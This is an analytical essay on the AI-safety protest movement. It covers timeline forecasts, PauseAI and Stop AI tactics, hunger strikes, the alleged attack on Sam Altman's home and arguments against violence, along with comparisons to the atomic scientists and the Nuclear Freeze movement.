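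He had noticed that AI seemed to keep getting more threatening while the catastrophe always seemed imminent. He suspected that some of the fear came from very early childhood distress, which people were projecting onto a real problem. He admitted that he wasn't sure and that the idea would be hard to disprove. He also thought that two decades of frightening people had led to burnout and ruthless tactics, and might have sped up AI development. He wanted the community to spend more time describing a future it would like to live in.

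The most common objection was to the date. One commenter said that about 80% of the predictions on record would still be consistent with a quiet 2028. Valentine replied that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. Another reader thought that people should rest more now and work harder as the danger approached, unless they expected the end within two years, so "sprinting now and chilling in 2028 seems like exactly the wrong policy". Someone else asked why people should wait until 2028 to calm down when they could do it now without giving up any useful work.

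Valentine had also wondered whether the AI 2027 team believed its date or had chosen one near enough to scare people. One member answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short."

Deciding in advance what would change one's mind is a good idea, but Valentine's condition is too vague. If he meant that AI would have changed little since 2025, METR's estimate already makes that unlikely. If he meant that the warnings would be growing louder but nobody would have died, the test cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real danger that is still approaching. Some commenters suggested a better sign. Spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate for many more years, so if growth slows around 2030 and superintelligence still hasn't arrived, people should expect a longer wait.

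### How much a quiet 2028 should change people's minds

Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. On the fast view, there is a 70% chance of superintelligence before 2029. On the slow view, the chance is 10%. If 2029 begins without superintelligence, Bayes' rule tells them how far to change their mind:

- The fast view was 50% likely and gave this outcome a 30% chance, so together they had a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
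- The slow view was 50% likely and gave it a 90% chance, so together they had a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- The fast view is now 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45) = 25% likely.

The fast view has lost half its credibility but is still a serious possibility. Suppose its supporters then give a 70% chance of superintelligence by some later date, while supporters of the slow view again give 10%. If that date passes without superintelligence, the probability that the fast view is right falls to 10%. People who keep moving the date should therefore expect others to trust them less each time.

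The calculation is only about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who thinks it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone has no reason to change that estimate just because it arrives later than forecast. The extra years might make people safer, but only if people use them well, for example to work out how to control such a system.

The calculation also assumes that nobody slowed AI down on purpose. If governments agree on a pause in 2027, we will learn very little from a quiet 2028 about which view was right. Valentine saw that campaigners could always use this as an excuse, by saying their warnings had worked. They could avoid that suspicion by stating now what would count as a slowdown, which clearly includes a treaty with inspections but not a few large marches.

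### Whether protests can grow fast enough

PauseAI UK reported that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months, reaching about 300 in February 2026. Its forecast for itself described a future in which a million people march through Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause.

If turnout doubles every seven months, growing from 300 marchers to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or nearly seven years, so the march would take place around December 2032. At the end of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects that AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers, about 2,600 people would march. That timeline is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's own message that there is no time left. Even Elmore's longer strategy would probably be over before a million people marched.

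So far the trend has held up well. It predicted about 730 people for the London march in November 2026, within the range reporters gave. But this may partly be luck, since the march followed September's surge of sign-ups. The starting figure is also doubtful, because about half of February's marchers came with Pull the Plug.

Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, did not want people to treat the seven-month figure as precise. One protest in 2025 was unusually small because he was too busy to put much work into it. He also prefers to measure growth against AI progress rather than the calendar. In his model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they become concerned, and better AI pushes more people past that point. If AI progress doubled in speed and protest growth kept pace, a crowd of 1,000 in November 2026 could reach a million around late 2029. That would still be too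 late for anyone who expects the decisive events in 2027.

PauseAI UK's scenario depends on a serious but survivable AI disaster suddenly making millions of people understand the danger, rather than on steady doubling. A critic multiplied a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling by a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond, and got 0.5%. Miller objected that a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster at about 30%. He is right that the critic should not have treated the disaster and the response as independent. But the September surge produced a march of at most about a thousand people, so it would take a far greater shock to bring out a million.

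PauseAI UK's other goal, a lobbying force of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, looks more achievable. In early 2026, about 100 people came to its events fairly reliably. Miller gave it about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world, or about 50% if it had ten staff. These are his own guesses, but they are modest for someone who was raising money at the time.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

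*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a famous psychological account of what happens to a group after its predicted date passes. The three researchers and several paid observers joined Dorothy Martin's group while pretending to believe in it. Martin had promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers before a flood. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than ever and began eagerly seeking converts, whom they had previously avoided. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict.

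In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* were false. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, through magazine articles, letters and talks with local teenagers. The three psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, which they described as a period of little recruiting, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman. They presented a similar conversation with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's eagerness to convert people.

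The researchers also helped create the faith they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that all his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the world being spared. The group soon broke up. Within months, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up.

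Kelly accepts that some members kept believing for a few days. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws much weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have tested in many other ways. Martin seems to have given up the date but kept the beliefs behind it.

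Researchers disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), Melton argued that they seldom fall apart. Lorne Dawson's 1999 review, quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, found mixed results but agreed that many survive. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that vanished, and that even among the published cases the most common outcome is that the group ends. Kelly says that two of five groups Melton counted as survivors had disintegrated immediately.

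This evidence comes mostly from small religious groups, and AI forecasters differ from Martin in giving probabilities and revising them before the date arrives. Still, it suggests that AI campaigns are more likely to lose some volunteers and donors after a quiet 2028 than to become fanatical. Their leaders will probably go on believing in the danger but stop mentioning the year. Kelly also found that groups did better when they based their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one leader's revelations. If anything similar is true of AI campaigns, those that cite published evidence should survive a wrong date better than those that depend on one person's foresight.

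### A warning without a date

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has warned of catastrophe since 1947 without giving a date. Its Doomsday Clock shows how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for the catastrophe. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight. The *Bulletin* moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and has kept it under two minutes since 2020.

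The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock names no date, so it isn't discredited when a year passes without disaster. The *Bulletin* can also move the hands back when governments do something useful, which isn't possible with a countdown to 2027. But a minute on the clock has no defined meaning in years or probability, so nobody can check whether the experts were right. The clock also did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the *Bulletin* could respond. And after so many years close to midnight, moving the clock a few seconds closer may not worry anyone.

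AI campaigners could avoid both problems by tying their warnings to events that people can check. They could say, for example, that governments must halt development before any company hands its research over to AI. That warning would be just as urgent whether that happened in 2027 or 2035, and campaigners would not have to apologise for getting the year wrong.

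## Urgency, civil disobedience and the rejection of violence

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates talk and how willing they are to do anything drastic. If AI could kill everyone within a few years, a letter to a member of Congress may look like a feeble response. Some critics conclude that campaigners don't believe their own warnings. Others think they do, and fear that somebody will eventually turn violent.

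Both kinds of critic rely on roughly the same argument:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Almost any act is justified if it would prevent that many deaths.
3. Extreme acts, including violence, would do more to stop AI than lawful protest does.
4. So people who accept the first premise should commit extreme acts.

Some critics argue that campaigners can't really accept the first premise, because they don't commit extreme acts. Others fear that someone will accept all the premises and turn to violence. But a campaigner can accept the first premise and reject the second or third, so marching peacefully doesn't show that they are insincere.

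### Replies to the argument

Uncertainty about the danger is by itself a weak reason for campaigners to avoid drastic action, because a 10% chance of extinction still means 800 million deaths on average. Uncertainty about what an extreme act would achieve is a stronger reason. Suppose a thousand people who fear AI each decide separately whether violence would help, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would. At least one of them will almost certainly make that mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. People can avoid it by following a shared rule, such as a flat ban on violence, instead of their own calculations.

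The third premise is also hard to believe. Several companies in at least two countries build advanced AI, and thousands of people know how to do it, so hurting one person or damaging one building would not stop them. Such an attack would win the companies sympathy, drive away volunteers and encourage governments to treat campaigners as a security threat. The extreme stakes that make success more valuable also make a backlash more harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 volunteers, an attack that lowered the chance of a treaty from 6% to 4% would lead to 16 million more deaths on average.

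Threats would also be a poor basis for a lasting treaty, because politicians who gave in to them would have a strong reason to abandon it once they felt safe. Campaigners who hurt people would be risking other people's lives without their consent, which is what PauseAI accuses AI companies of doing.

The second premise is that killing is justified if it saves more lives than it takes. Transformer illustrates the reasoning with the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Many people would pull the lever, but far fewer think a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs, which suggests that they don't think good results justify everything. Some philosophers hold that such limits no longer apply when enough lives are at stake, and here the number is eight billion. But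 even they would want to be nearly certain that the act would work and that nothing milder would, and nobody planning an attack over AI could be certain of either.

Critics sometimes argue that the movement accepts force, because Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban announced in advance. People can reasonably object that this risks a war, but it does not permit private citizens to attack anyone.

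### PauseAI's rule and Stop AI's blockades

None of these replies rules out all law-breaking. Someone who sits in a company's doorway hurts nobody, and police can remove them within minutes. Civil disobedience is nonviolent law-breaking as a form of protest. It also differs from ordinary crime because protesters act in public and usually accept the punishment.

Some supporters of AI safety have argued for civil disobedience since 2023. *Alistair's Shortform* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that everyone will die and the open letter asking for a pause, then lists ways to press for one, including picketing AI offices and walkouts by AI researchers. Most of the list comes from the British climate movement. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes how campaigners come to such tactics. Researchers warn of a danger and are ignored, so people demonstrate, and when that fails too,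 they start targeting the places that cause the harm. This is a fair description of how movements escalate, but it doesn't show that escalation works.

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In an interview for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore described a lawful demonstration at the Capitol and the meetings with members of Congress around it as "democratic change through democratic means". The rule fits PauseAI's strategy, since a politician who is nervous about discussing AI will be more nervous about appearing with people who face criminal charges.

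Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, whom Elmore had expelled over this rule, founded Stop AI in 2024. Police arrested Reichstadter for chaining the doors of OpenAI's offices shut. The case was due for trial in September 2025, according to TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*. Stop AI hoped the trial would put the danger of extinction before a jury. In November a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A month later Reichstadter was in the county jail, accused of defying a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI's premises.

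Blocking a lobby hardly delays AI research, because engineers can work elsewhere. The group Stop AI could achieve something with its blockades only by attracting attention, and Altman's subpoena probably attracted more than any blockade did.

### The crisis over Sam Kirchner

In late 2025, Kirchner, then 27 and one of Stop AI's founders, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, in an internal dispute. Goldman writes that Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. The group feared he might attack OpenAI, so it warned the company and the police. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place.

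No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, so he has not been available to respond to the claims about what he said and did, and no court has tested them.

The remaining leaders did the right thing by reporting a friend and co-founder before anyone was hurt. But the crisis shows that a group's commitment to nonviolence depends on people who may change under strain. Despair and burnout are common enough in this work that other groups should expect something similar. They can prepare by deciding who will take a worried volunteer's call and when to involve the police. Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, which at least means one person's collapse would not leave it without direction.

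### The protest at Anthropic's stock market debut

Reichstadter kept blocking doors. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better AI systems. Pho, who reported on the protest in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), saw police handcuff at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the lobby doors. A police lieutenant said police would release them with a ticket and a court date.

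Tadepalli (2026), a supporter, thought in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that the protest was well attended and energetic, especially for one planned in a couple of days, but "way too friendly to Anthropic". One sign asked "What did METR see?", which few passers-by would have understood. Another reminded the company that it had promised not to push the frontier. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that reporters would see a family squabble and the public would miss the urgency.

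Part of the reason is that many protesters know and like people who work there. The criticism is useful because it separates how forceful a message is from whether a tactic is legal. A lawful crowd can plainly demand that Anthropic stop, and four people can get themselves arrested at a protest whose signs only insiders understand.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

A hunger striker hurts nobody else, and fasting on a pavement is usually legal, but a hunger strike is much more drastic than a march. It can work by showing how serious the striker is, or by making the target afraid of being blamed for a death.

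Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's office on 1 September 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard, he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with a security guard and said he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him.

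A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi demanded much less than Reichstadter. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. He told the magazine Dazed that he had looked for a demand Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

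The demand was clever because agreeing would have committed Google DeepMind to stop only if its rivals did too, and might still have made those rivals less sure that a race was inevitable. In the earlier model of two companies, such a promise could sway a trapped rival but not a reckless one.

Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet fasted for longer, and Reichstadter fasted the longest, for 30 days. Trazzi said that a colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. The strikes got international press coverage, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that neither company responded.

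After the fast, Trazzi took the same demand to the Stop the AI Race rally, which he organised in San Francisco in March 2026. The rally asked company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did. Somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

### Elliot Callender's strike

On 23 November 2026, four days after the arrests at Anthropic, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside the company. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, and had said he could continue for 40 days or more.

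TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could halt all its AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify such a treaty, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to halt RSI in the United States. The easiest condition for Anthropic to meet is a notice on every product headed "AI might kill everyone", with an explanation of the danger. Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

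The other four have little to do with the company. Callender would stop if his health fell below limits he has set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time. It is sensible to set a health limit and to leave himself a way out that doesn't depend on winning. But a list this long and strange is hard for a passer-by to remember. He would have done better to ask only for the warning. Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so he could have asked why its customers should not read the same thing.

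*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Other activists supported Callender. Sky Parker joined him for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several people sat with him around a table of empty plates.

People who share the strikers' fears disagree about the tactic. After the 2025 strikes began, one effective altruist argued that a fast could not force Anthropic to do anything and would mostly impress people who already agreed. It would also encourage others to harm themselves for the same attention, this person argued. Another, who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests, was about 90% confident that they work but very unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes. Even so, this reviewer thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss hunger strikes.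 A third wanted the community to assume that anyone ready to risk their life for the cause had probably miscalculated.

The third view seems right. A striker who dies or suffers lasting damage loses decades of campaigning, and no AI company has yet changed anything in response to a fast. The strikes show commitment, but only to people who hear about them, and a short fast with medical supervision and one clear demand would show nearly as much.

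### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he carried out the attack, then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill the people inside. They also say he was carrying a document that listed AI executives. Court filings describe writings in which he warned of "impending extinction", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

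The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). He also faces two federal charges, one for an unregistered firearm and one for trying to destroy property with explosives (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. The district attorney calls the incident a "targeted attack" on Altman. The suspect's parents say that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

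On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors have to show enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant's diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of the usual prosecution, but that his lawyer was not asking for it at that stage. She said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. No conviction has been reported, so the account of what he did and why remains an allegation.

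Within 48 hours of the attack, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at the same house and later released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says he was never a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he was told firmly that it would, and that he never posted again.

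Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the movement shares the blame. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone is driven to extreme action when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can be radicalised even if no one calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence but says Elmore "is raising the stakes about doom". She also thinks the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 was a warning the movement ignored.

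Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objects to lumping together people who want to destroy technology by force and people who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century. They opposed the way employers were introducing the technology and turned to violence after nobody listened. In his view, ignoring such complaints breeds the resentment that leads a few people to extremes.

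Weiss-Blatt could mean that talk of extinction influenced this attacker's choice of target, or that it makes violence more common overall. If the allegations are true, the first claim is quite plausible, because someone who had never heard that AI might kill everyone would have had less reason to pick Altman. The second claim needs much more evidence. A great many people have heard the warning, but only a handful are even suspected of planning violence because of it. Transformer points out that decades of equally frightening talk about the climate have not produced the attacks on oil executives that her theory would predict. And without the warning about AI, someone in acute psychosis might have fixated on a different danger.

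Extinction talk also doesn't explain why so many strangers approved of the attack. Transformer found social media users celebrating it while people in AI safety condemned it. Those users seemed to be angry at billionaires, much like the people who made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione after the killing of an insurance executive in 2024. That kind of anger may be at least as dangerous as fear of superintelligence.

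Still, some of Weiss-Blatt's criticism is fair. A moderator could easily have missed the message about midnight, because it sounds like PauseAI's own announcement that there was "NO TIME LEFT". Leaders have also sometimes been careless. Before founding his own group, John Sherman said on a podcast that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs "and burn them down". The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him when the clips surfaced, a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

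Campaigners can keep warning about extinction without talking like that, and each time they can say what to do about the danger and what never to do. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence and harassment, and Elmore said her group vets its volunteers and controls its message closely. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible but unproven. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered nonviolent things to do, and if the charges are true, he turned to violence anyway.

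### What a radical flank does to the moderates

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, while the second group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more, but a radical agenda had no such effect.

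The study of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, looked at a real protest, in which activists disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people just before and just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to move further towards the charity. But the study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news the same week. A few weeks later Extinction Rebellion, a pioneer of such tactics, announced it would move away from public disruption.

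The researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that AI safety could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics, where some groups change how the public thinks and others press for specific measures. Radical groups may lose support for themselves, though. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalised property.

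PauseAI might therefore gain from Stop AI's blockades even if Stop AI became less popular. But the effect depends on contrast, so the public has to know that the two groups are separate. Friends of the Earth has been famous in Britain for half a century, while few people have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune put both in one headline as "anti-AI groups facing questions", though neither was involved in the attack. PauseAI's demand for a worldwide halt is also much more radical than anything most people associate with Friends of the Earth.

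The radical tactics that helped moderates in the 2022 experiments included property destruction and violence. However, participants were judging a written description for a few minutes, and nobody had actually been hurt and no government had to respond.

Real violence seems to have different effects. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American civil rights protests in the 1960s and found that white voters near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. To test whether violence caused the shift, he used rainfall in April 1968, since rain kept people off the streets after Martin Luther King's murder. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans in that year's presidential election. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined about a hundred mass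 nonviolent campaigns, mostly against governments or occupiers, and found that violent allies seldom helped them succeed, though they often succeeded despite such allies. Campaigns with violent allies also tended to attract fewer people, which matters for PauseAI because it already has too few.

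## Comparison with the movements against nuclear weapons

People campaigned against nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity's survival long before anyone marched against AI. From 1945 to 1947, scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to bring it under international control. In the early 1980s, a mass movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. The scientists had fame and inside knowledge, and the later movement had far more supporters than any AI group has had.

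### The atomic scientists

The scientists tried private persuasion first. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to coordinate with the Soviet Union. In 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, organised a petition to President Harry Truman against using the bomb on Japan. According to *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, both men could reach people in power, but neither got what he wanted.

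Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, did no better when he met Truman that October. Truman said the Soviets would never build one. Oppenheimer replied that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". This failure led the scientists to appeal to the public, according to *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023).

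Atomic scientists won their first public fight, which was against a bill in Congress that would have punished breaches of atomic secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The American Physical Society calls their publicity campaign unprecedented. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the military. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of a history by Jessica Wang, attributes the scientists' success to organising support in public.

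International control was a much bigger demand. The scientists supported a 1946 American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, to prevent countries from secretly making bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would run the dangerous stages of atomic production, such as uranium mining. Szilard and Albert Einstein founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists that year to educate the public. In a fundraising letter, Einstein (1947) asked for $1 million and wrote that "there is no secret and there is no defense". He meant that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb and that nothing could stop a bomb from reaching its target.

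Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, documents that many of the scientists frightened people on purpose. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you". The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little". A radio programme described Chicago after an atomic attack, where nobody buried the dead and troops closed the city for good. These warnings usually ended with an appeal for international control, because the scientists expected frightened citizens to demand it.

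Some people objected to the warnings about nuclear weapons at the time. Bohr wanted to hear more about what cooperation could achieve. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that people paid less attention to the warnings as they grew louder. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally", though he was also trying to interest the public in peaceful uses of the atom.

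Diplomacy was deadlocked by the end of 1946. The United States wanted inspections and guaranteed penalties in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. The Soviets tested a bomb of their own in August 1949. In January 1950 Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and most Americans supported him.

### Whether fear backfired

Boyer thinks the fear campaign helped cause this. The scientists had taught Americans that atomic bombs were terrifying, and once the Soviet Union had them too, Americans concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger bombs than anyone else. By then many of the activist scientists were exhausted and demoralised, and had drifted out of politics. One who stayed, Eugene Rabinowitch, wrote in 1951 that the campaign had left the public "half-educated". People had learned how destructive the bomb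 was but not that negotiation was the way to escape it, which led to "despair and confusion".

Other historians put less weight on fear. Melillo blames the lack of anything for people to do. In October 1945 only 17% of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the United Nations Security Council, so the scientists had many people to persuade. From late summer 1946, their radio announcements told listeners to read newspapers, form discussion groups and stay informed. In the terms of Witte's model, the scientists raised the threat without offering much of a remedy. They disagreed among themselves about the message and could not afford a pamphlet to explain more.

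Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, finds that atomic bombs did not particularly bother the American public in the first five years after the war, which casts doubt on an earlier step in Boyer's account. Boyer relies largely on articles, broadcasts and letters, which are better evidence of what people published than of what their audiences felt. If most Americans were never very afraid, the scientists' warnings can't have done much to make them want a hydrogen bomb.

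Wang emphasises anticommunism, according to Physics World. She argues that investigations and loyalty tests made it risky for scientists to speak out, so they began to negotiate in private and lost the public support that had given them influence. *Nuclear Protest Movements* adds that people often confused independent disarmament groups with Communist-led rivals.

Boyer accepts that the Cold War mattered. The Soviet bomb alone could explain most of the support for Truman's decision, and we cannot know what Americans would have wanted in 1950 if nobody had tried to scare them. Melillo's explanation has a similar weakness, because even a brilliant radio campaign could not have made Stalin accept inspections.

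Boyer's book also describes a case in which fear worked. In the 1950s Americans learned that nuclear tests were putting radioactive strontium into mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Boyer says activists used these fears to create pressure that was crucial to the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere. The harm was already happening, and governments could stop it without giving up any weapons. The treaty therefore achieved little disarmament, and the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them.

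### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg became interested in nuclear policy in her twenties while working as a typist in Stockholm, according to Baker's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2018). By 1979 she was a defence researcher, and that December she told a meeting of American peace groups to change their demand. The groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. If they asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them, she said, most Americans would agree. Her speech started a movement, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

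The new demand answered the usual objection that disarmers would leave the country defenceless, and it was easy to explain. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, one local organiser recalled thinking, "This is something I could talk to my neighbor about." In November 1980 activists put the idea on the ballot in western Massachusetts, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Cortright (2022) points out in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that these districts chose Ronald Reagan for president in the same election.

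Reagan's government then drove much of the movement's growth. Officials talked about fighting a limited nuclear war and told cities to plan for mass evacuation. In September 1981, 70% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility. On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York to demand a freeze. Boyer puts it at over 500,000, and Wittner at nearly a million. That autumn the Freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, in referendums covering about a third of the American electorate. Polls found average support of 72%.

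Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, supplied much of the movement's emotion. She was president of Physicians for Social Responsibility from 1978 to 1983 and spoke about nuclear war as a medical emergency. Her best-known talk, the "bombing run", described what a nuclear explosion would do to people and buildings. In 1981 she told 180 people at a San Francisco medical school that they lived on a "terminally ill planet", which needed round-the-clock care like any dying patient, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1981). Unlike the "bombing run", this comparison implied that somebody could help.

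The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Cortright calls it vague and non-binding, and says amendments had left it contradictory. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution. Forsberg had planned to spend several years building local support before approaching Congress, but sympathetic politicians introduced resolutions early and the campaign felt it had to go along with them.

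### Why it faded so quickly

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield in space that would destroy incoming missiles. Critics doubted it could work, but it gave frightened voters a different way to imagine being safe. Reagan also spoke more gently about the Soviet Union and promised negotiations. He was re-elected in a landslide in 1984, and by the late 1980s the campaign had dropped out of sight. When Boyer taught a course on nuclear culture in 1988 and 1989, one student who had been to the Central Park rally with her mother thought 50,000 people had attended.

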